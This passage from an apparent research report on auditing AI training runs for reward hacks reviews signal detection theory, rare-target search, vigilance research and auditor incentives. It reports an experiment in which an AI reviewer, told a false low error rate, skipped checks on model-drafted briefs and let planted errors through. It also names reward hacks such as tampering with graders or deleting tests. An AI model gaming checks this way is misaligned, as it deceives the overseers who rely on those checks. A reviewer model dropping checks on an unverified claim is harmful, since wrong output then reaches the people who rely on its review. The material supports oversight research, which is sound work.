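Lijo, an independent researcher, tested this prediction on an AI model, not on people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short financial briefs that a smaller model had drafted from company filings. Each brief gave three figures for each of three companies, and some drafts contained one figure that Lijo had deliberately made wrong. The reviewer could look up one line of a filing at a time, so checking a whole brief took nine lookups. Its instructions were to count each lookup as a loss of 3 minutes and each missed error as a loss of ten hours. A full check therefore took 27 minutes and was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

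When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but the increase was more abrupt than the model predicts. In 96% of reviews it made either no lookups or all nine. At a 2% error rate it made none in three-quarters of reviews, and from 10% upwards it made all nine in every review. Partial checks would have had some value, since a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

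In the main comparison, 30% of the drafts were wrong, but Lijo told the reviewer that 3% were. The reviewer then made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs. When it knew the true rate, it made lookups in all 40 reviews and no wrong figure got through. By the time values in the instructions, the misinformed reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per draft and caused 135 minutes of damage. It corrected every error that its lookups exposed, so it missed errors only when it didn't look up the relevant line.

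A warning didn't help. In another 40 reviews, Lijo told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but in 26 of them the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

At a true 3% error rate, skipping the check would have been the right decision at these prices. The reviewer reasoned sensibly from a false error rate, which is the mistake the theoretical model describes. The result doesn't show that human auditors would do the same, because people rarely receive explicit prices and don't usually work out a break-even rate. The study is also small, tests only one AI model, and uses planted errors. Lijo fixed the analysis in advance but did not register it with an outside body. For hack audits, the result is mainly a warning that AI reviewers might skip a check entirely if a developer tells them in the prompt that hacks are almost unknown.

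### Paying someone to read carefully

The ideal checker in Lijo's model treats the harm from a miss as her own. An employee usually doesn't, and her employer can't easily see how carefully she reads. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that motivating careful checking costs more as failures become rarer, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, this may lead a rational firm to delay adopting a better AI system, or to skip human review and accept occasional failures. A firm may even prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

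*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) gives a general version of the argument. Suppose a team pays its auditor a bonus for each output that she classifies correctly. Let p be the share of outputs that contain a hack, and let e be her effort on a scale from 0 to 1. Her chance of catching a hack is also e, and the cost of her effort is e²/2. She can pass every output without reading any and still earn the bonus on a share 1 − p of them, so effort increases her earnings only on outputs that contain hacks. With a bonus of B, she therefore chooses an effort of B × p, and an effort of 0.8 requires a bonus of 0.8/p.

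At 10% prevalence that bonus is 25 times the cost of her effort, at 1% it is 250 times, and at 0.1% it is 2,500 times. Yin and colleagues prove that any payment that depends only on how often the worker is right, however elaborate the rule, must grow without limit as errors become rarer. This includes payment based on spot checks of a random subset, because the subset also contains hardly any errors.

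Yin and colleagues propose planting errors, which in an audit would be seeded hacks, and paying the worker a bonus for each one caught. If 5% of outputs contain a seeded hack and the bonus is 16 (on a scale where full effort costs 0.5), the auditor chooses an effort of 0.8. The expected bonus is only 0.64 per output, and it stays the same however rare real hacks are. The scheme works only if the auditor can't tell seeded hacks from real ones without reading the outputs. Yin and colleagues tested it on simulated workers whose effort followed the model's equations, so there is no evidence yet of how people would respond.

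The contracting argument assumes that workers care only about pay and effort. Many people who audit training runs presumably also care whether the model cheats, and may have to deal with the consequences if it does. But there is evidence that effort falls when a machine seems reliable. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people put in less effort when they saw confident AI predictions. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) extends Bastani and Cachon's argument to workers who misjudge how capable the AI is, the same error that caused the harm in Lijo's experiment.

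Cachon advises making inspection faster, according to Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's article adds that oversight costs less when people can tell where the AI is likely to fail. For a hack audit, this means sending auditors to the environments with the weakest tests, where hacks are more common. Auditors then find more hacks per hour of reading and have more reason to keep looking.

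### What a clean audit shows

Misses also affect what a team can conclude when an audit finds nothing. Suppose auditors read 600 randomly chosen outputs from a run in which 0.5% of outputs are hacks, so the sample contains three hacks on average. The chance that the auditors find none is (1 − p × h)^600, where p is the prevalence and h is the hit rate. This chance is about 7% with a 90% hit rate and about 22% with a 50% hit rate.

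The same formula gives an upper limit on the hack rate after a clean audit. The usual convention is to find the prevalence at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance, which works out at about

3 / (N × h)

where N is the number of outputs the auditors read. Statisticians know the version with a perfect hit rate as the rule of three.

| Hit rate | Chance that 600 outputs at 0.5% prevalence yield no reported hacks | 95% upper limit on the hack rate after a clean audit of 600 |
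|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 7% | 0.56% |
| 50% | 22% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 74% | 5% |

A team that assumes its auditors miss nothing will conclude from the clean audit that the hack rate is below 0.5%. If the auditors catch half the hacks, the audit rules out only rates above 1%. If they catch a tenth, as the ideal auditor does at 1% prevalence when a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the hack rate could be as high as 5%. These limits hold only if the sample is random and someone investigates every report and discards the false alarms.

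Lijo uses the rule of three to work out when a person could stop checking. He puts the break-even error rate, below which checking is no longer worthwhile, at 0.85%. If checkers catch every error, they need to review 352 drafts in a row without finding one to be 95% confident that the error rate is below that. If they catch half of the errors, they need about 700.

These formulas need the hit rate from the audit itself, which may be lower than the rate in a practice test. The auditor with a d′ of 2 and a 20-to-1 cost ratio would catch more than 84% of the hacks in a practice set where half the outputs were hacks. If she expects 0.5% of the outputs in the real audit to be hacks, her best criterion gives a hit rate of 44%. An audit of 600 outputs that finds no hacks then puts the limit at about 1.1%, but a team that used 84% would report a limit of 0.6%.

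## Laboratory experiments on rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, as the theory predicts. Laboratory experiments show this more cleanly than any other kind of study, because the experimenter knows where every target is and can change how often targets appear without changing the targets themselves. Nearly all of these experiments use pictures that take a few seconds to search, which is very different from reading a transcript.

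### From one display in two to one in a hundred

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of objects on a noisy background, a little like an X-ray of a suitcase. Observers missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They hardly ever reported a tool that wasn't there (the false-alarm rate was 0.03%). They also declared displays empty much sooner at 1% prevalence than at 50%, and Wolfe and colleagues suggested that the observers were giving up in less time than it takes, on average, to find a target.

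In another experiment, the team mixed common and rare targets in the same session. Observers missed 11% of the most common targets, 25% of the less common ones and 52% of the rarest. As in the two-letter search by Becker and colleagues, early quitting alone can't easily explain this gap.

The displays in these experiments were quite artificial. *Errors in Low Prevalence Visual Search* (2010) describes a replication in which observers looked for guns and knives in virtual bags assembled from real X-ray images. They missed 18% of the weapons when half the bags contained one, and 40% when only 1% did. This more realistic task was harder, and rarity again raised the miss rate by more than 20 percentage points.

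### Targets rarer than one in a thousand

Hack rates in training can be well below 1%, and rates that low are hard to test in a laboratory. At 0.1% prevalence, a participant has to search about a thousand displays to encounter one target. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, avoided this problem by using data from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game whose players search simulated X-rays of carry-on luggage for prohibited items.

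The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from about 200 million searches in which players looked for 78 prohibited items. Thirty of those items appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

The hit rate rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency, and this curve accounted for 92% of the variation between items. On a logarithmic curve, the hit rate falls by as many percentage points when frequency drops from 1% to 0.1% as when it drops from 10% to 1%. If that holds for hacks, auditors' hit rate keeps falling as hacks become rarer, even when hacks are already rare.

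The comparison was not controlled. The rare items were different objects from the common ones, and some may have been harder to recognize. Players also had little chance to learn what a rare item looks like, so unfamiliarity may account for part of the gap. But auditors face unfamiliar targets too, because they may never have seen a hack that a model has just discovered.

Detection in the game depended on how often each item appeared, not on how often prohibited items appeared overall. Mitroff and Biggs point out a similar pattern in mammography, where about 0.5% of mammograms show cancer but fewer than 0.05% show architectural distortion, one sign of it. Similarly, in a run with a 1% hack rate, most of the hacks could be hard-coded answers, with only one transcript in 10,000 showing the model tampering with the grader. The game results suggest that an auditor would be much worse at detecting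 the grader tampering than the overall hack rate implies.

### Hasty key presses

A "miss" in these experiments means pressing "absent" when a target is present, and people can do this even after seeing the target. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that such errors explained most of the increase in misses when targets are rare. After hundreds of empty displays, an observer gets into the habit of pressing "absent" and may do so just before she notices the tool she is looking for.

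They tested this on 20 young adults, who searched displays of 3 to 18 objects for a tool. Each person saw 200 displays at 50% prevalence, 200 at 10% and 1,000 at 2%. Only ten of them could reverse their last answer, by pressing Escape during the next display. Nobody received feedback, so anyone who corrected a miss must have noticed it unaided.

| Miss rate | 50% prevalence | 10% prevalence | 1–2% prevalence |
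|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues, tools | 7% | 16% | 30% |
| *Errors in Low Prevalence Visual Search*, weapons in bags | 18% | not reported | 40% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections allowed | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, corrections allowed, first answers | 8% | 19% | 27% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, corrections allowed, final answers | 4% | 10% | 10% |

The two groups' first answers were equally poor, but the group that could correct its answers did so, and 94% of the corrections fixed a miss. After corrections, the miss rate no longer rose significantly as targets became rarer. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that target prevalence does not affect errors when people can correct them.

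That conclusion is strong for a study of ten people who each saw 20 targets in the 2% condition. Even after corrections, they missed 10% of rare targets and 4% of common ones, and a study this small could easily fail to detect a real difference of that size.

Other teams then repeated the test with harder displays. In three experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that the prevalence effect persisted when observers could correct their answers. Caruso and colleagues summarize earlier results from Rich and colleagues (2008) as suggesting that simple displays encourage habitual key presses, and that forcing people to delay their answers can reduce the shift in criterion. These findings fit together fairly well. Observers can correct a miss in a simple display because they have usually seen the target by the time they press a key, but they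 may never find it in a cluttered display.

An auditor who reads a transcript for several minutes is unlikely to pass a hack by pressing the wrong key. Fleck and Mitroff thought that hasty responses would not explain radiologists' errors, because radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and read fewer than 100 a day. Their own participants answered 1,400 times at under three seconds each. So the misses that matter for audits are the ones that remain when people have time to correct themselves, and the results with harder displays suggest that there are still many of these. The audit equivalent of a habitual key press is probably scrolling to the end and marking the output clean before thinking about it.

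### Were the observers being unreasonable?

Fleck and Mitroff published false-alarm rates as well as miss rates, which is enough to calculate discriminability (d′) and criterion (c) for the group that could not make corrections. In the equal-variance model, d′ is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) and c is −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve.

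| Prevalence | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 81% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 0.99 |
| 2% | 69% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.37 |

Discriminability stayed the same while the criterion moved steadily towards "absent". An ideal observer with a d′ of 3.7 would have raised its criterion by about 1.04 between 50% and 2% prevalence, however it weighed misses against false alarms. These observers raised theirs by about 0.78, so the size of the shift doesn't show that rarity made them irrational. But they were too reluctant to report a tool at every prevalence, given that they had been told it was imperative not to miss one. These figures are rough because each false-alarm rate is based on about seven or fewer false alarms across the whole group.

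The calculation can't settle the dispute about hasty key presses, because a habit of pressing "absent" and a cautious judgement about doubtful objects both lower hits and false alarms together, which raises c.

### When there is nothing to quit

Observers can also miss a target because they stop searching too soon, and when to stop is one of the two settings that Wolfe and Van Wert proposed. Experiments with continuous displays test this explanation by removing the decision to stop. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people watched an array of circles that changed colour and pressed the space bar when one turned a particular green. Each target stayed green for two seconds, and a 15-minute session contained either 60 targets or 10. People missed a larger share of the targets when they were rare, even when the experimenters held the total number of targets constant.

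The drifting-letter experiments by Becker and colleagues were larger and found a modest effect. In the first, 193 people searched for a single letter that appeared in either 40% or 10% of six-second periods. Averaged over still and moving displays, they found 48% of the targets at the higher rate and 44% at the lower one. In the second, which used two target letters, the figures were 41% and 37%. These drops of four or five points are much smaller than the roughly 20 points in the earlier experiments, partly because 10% is not very rare. False alarms did not clearly fall with prevalence either, so the drop doesn't look like the usual criterion shift.

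None of this shows that quitting is unimportant when people can quit, as auditors always can.

Lapses of attention may also contribute to misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) examined how often 60 people's attention drifted while they searched for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If they are right, lowering the criterion would do little for an auditor who looks over the code while thinking about something else. Even the 10% targets, however, were far more common than hacks would be in a well-run audit.

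### The studies taken together

In a meta-analysis that appeared in July 2026, Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a low prevalence, between 1% and 30%, with a medium one, between 40% and 60%. They expressed every difference as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two conditions by the spread of scores among people.

For the criterion, g was −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46), where the minus sign means that people were stricter at low prevalence. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of this size means that about 96% of people searching for rare targets are stricter than the average person searching for common ones. For discriminability, g was 0.13 (interval −0.11 to 0.37), which is consistent with no change. Because g is measured against the spread among people, −1.80 can't be put into the formula for the best c.

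The shift grew by about 0.05 for each percentage point of difference in prevalence. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, between medical images and simulated baggage, objects or letters, or between timed and untimed searches. Too few of the studies used simple shapes for a comparison.

The range of prevalences is a bigger problem for applying the result to audits. Most of the low-prevalence conditions were between 2% and 5%, and few were below 1%. Caruso and colleagues describe the relationship between prevalence gap and criterion shift as roughly linear. A straight line predicts almost no further change between 2% and 0.1%, because the gap from 50% grows by less than two percentage points. The logarithmic curve in the Airport Scanner data predicts a large drop in hits over the same range. Signal detection theory supports the logarithmic curve,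 because the best criterion depends on the logarithm of the odds. For an observer with a d′ of 2 who counts both errors as equally bad, the best criterion rises from 1.9 at 2% prevalence to 3.5 at 0.1%. The straight line probably describes the tested range and should not be extended below it.

There are also signs that the average is too large. Smaller studies tended to report bigger criterion shifts, a pattern that can arise when small studies with weak results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think the pattern more likely reflects real differences between the experiments, and they note that the expected range for a new study, from −3.50 to −0.10, is entirely negative. That is a good reason to trust the direction of the effect, but less so its size, because the upper end of the range is close to zero. Caruso and colleagues were also able to obtain the necessary data for fewer than half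 of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria.

### When rarity makes people report more

In some tasks rarity has the opposite effect. Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people dots ranging from purple to blue, one at a time, and asked whether each dot was blue. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Something similar happened when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were unethical. This effect, in which people widen a category to include milder cases as its examples become rare, is called prevalence-induced concept change. Caruso and colleagues report one explanation, that a long run of "no" answers makes people doubt their idea of what they are looking for.

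The participants in Levari's experiments received no feedback on whether their answers were right. Lyu and colleagues (2021) ran a similar task with and without feedback. Without it, people widened the category as its examples became rarer, but with it they became stricter, as in the low-prevalence effect. Papesh and colleagues (2018) found that people matching photographs of unfamiliar faces showed a low-prevalence effect only when they received feedback.

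The pattern is less clear in search tasks. Song and Wolfe (2024) had people watch for road hazards, and Lyu and colleagues (2025) had novices and experts look for blast cells, an immature type of blood cell that can indicate leukaemia. In both studies, people with feedback became stricter about what they counted as a target when targets were rare. Without feedback they did not become stricter, but they did not reliably count more things as targets either.

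Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found that people searching for letters counted more things as targets when targets were rarer. In the experiment, 106 people got feedback after each display and did blocks with 80% and 20% prevalence, in either order. At 20% they missed more targets and spent less time on empty displays. Another 98 people did the same task without feedback. Prevalence had no reliable effect on their misses, but they raised more false alarms when targets were rarer. The result comes from a conference poster, and a prevalence of 20% is not very rare.

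The meta-analysis found a feedback effect in the same direction as these experiments did. Feedback after every display increased the criterion shift by about 0.97 on the g scale, with a wide interval of 0.08 to 1.86. A summary at the end of each block of displays had no detectable effect, but all six estimates of that effect came from one publication.

Even so, feedback can't be the whole explanation. Fleck and Mitroff gave none, and their participants missed three times as many targets at 2% prevalence as at 50%. But before each set of displays, participants saw a message on the screen saying how common targets would be. Caruso and colleagues also cite Cox, Kravitz and Mitroff (2021), who found that small differences in the initial instructions strongly affected search when there was no feedback. The simplest reading is that an announcement can convince people that targets are rare, just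 as feedback can.

The laboratory results don't clearly predict how auditors will behave. Auditors seldom learn what they missed, so their situation is closer to that of the no-feedback groups than to that of most laboratory participants. Their misses should therefore rise less than the headline figures suggest. But auditors usually have some idea of the hack rate from colleagues or earlier audits, and that belief could make them require more evidence before flagging a hack, even without feedback.

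Concept change seems most likely where the definition of a hack is vague. A program that deletes its tests is clearly cheating, but it is harder to say whether a solution is a hack if it handles one awkward test input separately and solves the rest properly. If a team fixes its training environments and the blatant hacks disappear, an auditor might start to flag these borderline solutions. The reported hack rate would then stay level while the real one fell, and the team could conclude that its fixes had failed. This is a prediction from experiments with dots, letters and faces, and it depends on the auditor having no fixed set of examples to compare each output against.

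### Remedies that plant nothing

Psychologists have tried many ways of reducing the effect, mostly without success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarizes seven attempts by Wolfe's group in 2007, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. Only bursts of searching with frequent targets and feedback improved detection of rare targets, and they also increased false alarms. Unlike these bursts, which work by adding targets, the methods below don't change the items.

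**Forcing people to slow down.** In the experiment with virtual bags, observers received a "speeding ticket" warning whenever they declared a bag safe too quickly. They slowed down by about 0.7 seconds but still missed 40% of weapons at 2% prevalence. Observers without warnings missed the same share at 1% prevalence. Fleck and Mitroff suggested that the warnings may have distracted people or taught them to wait before starting to search, and that the delay may have been too short to break the habit of answering "absent". Results from Rich and colleagues are more encouraging, but they concern simple displays, where hasty answers cause more of the errors.

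In 2010, Kunar, Rich and Wolfe split each display in two and showed one half before the other, but this also failed to counteract the effect. Giving people more viewing time doesn't guarantee that they will spend more time looking. In the still version of Becker's first experiment, each display stayed up for six seconds whatever people did, but they still answered "absent" about a quarter of a second sooner when targets were rarer. A rule that auditors must keep each transcript open for five minutes could fail for the same reason, since auditors could stop reading before the time is up.

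In the virtual-bag experiment, two people saw the same sequence of bags, and their joint miss rate was only slightly lower than one person's. If two people each miss 40% of targets independently, both will miss the same target only 16% of the time. But the additional misses that rarity caused were not independent, so the second observer tended to miss the same weapons as the first.

Later evidence on double reading is more favourable. Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips reported in 2021 that it does reduce misses in low-prevalence search. In searches for a T among Ls, most misses also seem to be chance lapses, which a second reader can catch, rather than targets that everyone overlooks. In a hack audit, the benefit presumably depends on why the first auditor missed the hack. A second auditor may well catch a hack that the first scrolled past, but is less likely to help if both believe the model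 never cheats or if neither knows the trick.

Miyazaki (2015) compared people's searches for a tool with and without a video camera recording them. They missed fewer targets on camera, whether the targets were common or rare, but they still missed rare targets more often than common ones. The improvement might fade once people get used to the camera, which can't be tested in a short experiment.

Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, found that people detected rare targets more quickly and accurately when rewards were unequal across targets than when they were equal. When reward and prevalence conflicted, prevalence affected performance more. A bonus for finding new kinds of hack may therefore help, without making up for how rarely auditors see them.

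**Asking for the most suspicious item.** In similarity search, which Taylor and colleagues tested in 2022, people pick the item on every display that most resembles the target, whether or not a target is there, instead of deciding whether one is present. The usual low-prevalence effect appeared with ordinary instructions, but the researchers could not detect it when people used similarity search on the same displays.

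Similarity search does not depend on either of the settings that rarity seems to alter. People cannot answer "absent", so they have no habitual answer to fall back on, and they have to compare several items before choosing one. But someone still has to decide afterwards whether the chosen item is a target, and that person can be too strict.

The method would be easy to try in an audit. For each output, the auditor would mark the passage that looks most like a reward hack and rate how suspicious it is, even if the whole output seems fine. A second person could then check the passages rated most suspicious. This would take longer than passing clean outputs at a glance, and because a transcript isn't divided into separate items to choose among, the auditor might simply mark the first odd line. Still, of the remedies that add no targets, this one has the most promising laboratory result, and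 a team could test it on transcripts with known hacks.

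## Experiments on long watching and checking sessions

Experiments on rare targets mostly compare searches for common and rare things, while vigilance experiments follow the same people over time. Psychologists still disagree about why detection falls during a session. The reason matters for audits because an auditor who has come to require too much evidence before flagging a hack needs different help from one whose attention has drifted.

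### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators missed more and more German submarines as their watches went on, although they were well trained and had every reason to try. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to investigate. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the test Mackworth designed. A pointer moved round a plain white surface, one step each second, and observers had to report when it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or on about 1% of its moves.

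Some people watched for one hour and others for two. Another group watched for two half-hour sessions separated by a half-hour break, and the break fully reversed the drop in detection. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review that applies this research to tank crews, reports that detection falls by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour watch.

In another version, people watched the clock while waiting for a telephone message. It came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder, and their performance rose sharply. Mackworth told a different group to expect more signals after an hour, when an aircraft on a second display would enter a danger zone, but this had no effect. The interruption may therefore have helped more than the encouragement.

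Later experiments found a similar time course. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites a 1974 analysis by Teichner, in which detection stopped declining after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of the loss in the first 15. In very demanding tasks, detection can start to fall within the first few minutes. These are group averages, and *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) notes that individuals rarely follow such a smooth curve. If auditors follow the average pattern, a team that compares their second hour with their third will see little change, because most of the loss will already have happened.

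### Fast pace and judging from memory

In 1977, Parasuraman and Davies tried to work out which vigilance tasks make people worse at telling targets from non-targets over time, rather than less willing to report them. They classified tasks mainly by event rate and by whether people judge each item from memory (a "successive" task) or with everything they need in front of them (a "simultaneous" task). The event rate is the number of items people judge each minute, targets or not. An auditor who checks a patch against a task description she read ten minutes ago is doing a successive task, which becomes simultaneous if she keeps the description open beside the patch.

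Parasuraman and Davies concluded that discriminability (d′) falls only when people judge from memory and the items arrive quickly, at least one every 2.5 seconds. Even then it doesn't always fall.

Parasuraman tested this in 1979 with sounds that came 15 or 30 times a minute. In the side-by-side task, listeners heard bursts of noise and had to detect a tone inside some of them. In the memory task, they heard tones and had to detect slightly louder ones, so they had to remember how loud the usual tone was. Over three 15-minute blocks, hits and false alarms fell in all four combinations of task and pace, which suggests that listeners became stricter about reporting a target. Sensitivity (d′) fell only in the fast memory task.

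A larger analysis complicated this account. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues, which covered 138 conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. In the vast majority of conditions, d′ or a similar measure was lower at the end of the session than at the start. The average effect size was 0.73 and the median was 0.55. These figures aren't comparable with the effect sizes in the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, because See and colleagues divided each fall by the error term for the effect of time, not by the spread of scores among people.

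See and colleagues also separated sensory tasks, where the target differs physically from other items (for example in brightness or loudness), from cognitive tasks, which use symbols such as letters or digits. For sensory judgements from memory, the predicted loss grew from almost nothing at the slowest pace to an effect size of about 1.0 at the fastest. Cognitive judgements made side by side showed a similar but smaller increase, to about 0.5. For sensory judgements made side by side and cognitive judgements from memory, a faster pace slightly reduced the predicted loss. Cognitive judgement from memory is probably the closest to checking code against a remembered specification, so the rule that speed and memory together cause the problem may not hold for auditors.

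### Why a falling hit rate is hard to explain

See and colleagues interpreted their results as evidence of a real loss in the ability to tell targets from non-targets. Others had long thought that observers mainly become more reluctant to report targets. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory attributed the effect of time to a stricter criterion for reporting, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a fall in d′, which measures the ability to tell targets from non-targets. A 1977 review by John Swets concluded that the criterion consistently became stricter, often by enough to account for the whole fall in hits. When d′ did fall significantly, it fell by about 20%.

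A third explanation is that people stop paying attention for short periods. They may look away, doze or think about something else, and during these lapses they report nothing.

Suppose an auditor starts a session with a d′ of 3 and a criterion of 1, and her hit rate falls from 69% to 50%. The table shows what each explanation of the drop predicts under the equal-variance model.

| | Hit rate | False alarms per 1,000 clean outputs |
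|---|---|---|
| Start of the session | 69% | 6 |
| Later, with a stricter criterion (c = 1.5) | 50% | 1 |
| Later, with lower discriminability (d′ = 2) | 50% | 23 |
| Later, with lapses on 28% of outputs | 50% | 4 |

The three cases differ only in their false alarms, which are rare. If the auditor reads 100 clean outputs in the last hour, the expected number of false alarms is 0.1 with a stricter criterion and 0.4 with lapses, so she will most likely raise none either way. Even 1,000 clean outputs would leave some doubt about which had happened.

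Calculating d′ in the usual way can then be misleading. Suppose the auditor finds 14 of 20 hacks in the first hour and 10 of 20 in the last, with no false alarms among 100 clean outputs in either hour. The formula for d′ doesn't work with a false-alarm rate of zero, so analysts often count half a false alarm instead. That gives a d′ of 3.1 in the first hour and 2.6 in the last. The drop comes entirely from the hit rate, and a stricter criterion or a few lapses could have produced the same data without any loss of discriminability.

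Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that many reported losses of discriminability arose in this way. In their experiment, which Klein and Feltmate describe, people watched a series of words and responded to the names of four-legged creatures. For one group, some of the non-target words were names of other creatures, which were easier to mistake for targets. d′ appeared to fall over time when the researchers counted all the non-target words, but it held steady when they compared the targets only with the other creatures. The criterion still became stricter in that comparison.

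Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored large parts of the literature. Klein and Feltmate agree, and they reject the idea that discriminability never falls. But they accept that it can appear to fall when the false-alarm rate is very low, or when people stop responding or guess for periods. In one large dataset, the fall appeared only among people whose false-alarm rate was close to zero.

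A better test uses targets that range from barely noticeable to obvious. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley explain the method in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*. Researchers plot how often people report a target against the target's strength, which usually gives an S-shaped curve. A stricter criterion moves the curve sideways, and lower discriminability makes it less steep. Lapses lower its top, because a person who isn't paying attention misses even obvious targets. McCarley and Yamani used this method in 2021 and found signs of all three changes, but two later studies found reliable evidence only for a stricter criterion and lapses.

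In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (Skinner, Cook and colleagues, 2026), people watched a stream of images and judged whether each one stayed on the screen for a short or a long time. One in ten stayed for the long time. Every image required an answer, so the researchers could measure lapses by counting missing answers. The criterion rose by about 0.07 per block of about five minutes, while d′ showed no reliable change. Missing answers also became more common, but they didn't cause the change in criterion.

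This is good evidence that people become stricter, but weaker evidence that d′ stays constant. d′ fell by an estimated 0.02 per block, but a fall of about 0.06, nearly as large as the rise in the criterion, is within the margin of error. Overall, a stricter criterion has the most consistent support, followed by lapses. Some demanding tasks may also lower d′, but the older studies probably exaggerate how often this happens.

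### Expectations from practice

People may become stricter during a session because they began by expecting too many targets. Klein and Feltmate describe Craig's 1978 analysis of 30 published studies, which found strong support for the idea that observers first overestimate how common targets are and report too many, then cut back until they make about as many reports as there are targets. The auditor in the first worked example made 26 reports when there were 10 hacks. If she followed this pattern, she would gradually come down to about 10 reports, and some of the ones she dropped would be real hacks.

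Practice is one source of these expectations. In experiments that Colquhoun and Baddeley published in 1964 and 1967, people who practised with frequent signals detected more in the main session than people who practised with rare ones. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports this advantage whether signals in the main session were frequent or rare. Practice with frequent signals makes people readier to report signals at the start of the main session, and part of the decline that follows comes from adjusting to the true rate.

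Many audit teams would train new auditors on sets with plenty of hacks, since a set with one hack in 1,000 outputs teaches very little. Such an auditor may do well in her first real session and then find a smaller share of the hacks as she learns how rare they are, even if she isn't tired. Rest would probably not restore her hit rate, because she would still know that hacks are rare. A team that measured her only in the first hour would overestimate how well she would do later.

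### Judging the meaning of symbols

Reading code is a cognitive task in See and colleagues' sense, because the auditor has to work out what the symbols mean. Results on such tasks are very inconsistent. In experiments by Warm and colleagues in 1984, people looked at pairs of digits. When the target was any pair that differed by no more than one, detection fell over time. When the digits also had to add up to between 4 and 14, detection gradually improved. Other researchers failed to find the same improvement with complex tasks, and the 1995 meta-analysis suggested that it occurs only under very particular conditions.

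Some studies found little or no change over time. But in a 2019 experiment by Claypoole and colleagues, in which people again compared digits, the hit rate fell by about 35 percentage points between the first six minutes and the next six.

Gyles and colleagues think that the choice of tasks explains some of this disagreement. Two digits either differ by more than one or they don't, so mistakes on that task are probably slips or guesses, which d′ is not suited to measuring. Other "cognitive" tasks may have tested eyesight instead. In one, people looked for lowercase letters among capitals, and the decline was larger when the letters appeared away from the centre of vision or among distractors.

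Their own experiment, with 180 people in the analysis, avoided both problems. Participants imagined they were cybersecurity officers watching network activity. Every 1.5 seconds they saw four three-digit numbers, which tended to be below 500 when activity was normal and above 500 when it was malicious. Individual numbers varied a lot, so people had to estimate the average. Malicious activity appeared on 20% of the displays.

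Over 12 minutes, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate each fell by about one percentage point, too little to be clear evidence of a decline. In the statistical model, lapses rose from about 5% to 7% of displays, and people became less likely to guess "malicious" when they lapsed. But they also became slightly better at estimating the averages, which partly made up for the lapses.

The criterion didn't become stricter, even though malicious activity had appeared on half of the displays during practice. Participants knew that it would be less frequent in the main session, and the instructions gave them a number, 500, to judge against. Both may have helped them keep a steady standard. A written definition of a reward hack, with examples, might also help auditors do this, although few hacks can be judged against a number.

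This result doesn't show that cognitive work is safe from the decrement, because the session was short and signals were at least ten times as common as in Claypoole's experiment, where they made up 2% of items or fewer. Gyles and colleagues suggest that the difference in signal frequency may help explain why their effect was so much smaller. Audits usually have rare targets too, so Claypoole's result is more worrying for them, but auditors don't have to judge a transcript in a second or two.

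Practice may also matter. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes a 1981 experiment in which Fisk and Schneider gave people several hundred practice trials, until they could do one kind of detection task automatically. Their performance on that task stayed steady, while performance on tasks that needed deliberate effort showed the usual decline. An auditor may learn to notice a familiar trick, such as a program that exits early with a success status, almost without effort. But working out whether unusual code solves the problem honestly will probably always take deliberate thought.

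### Breaks, variety and pace

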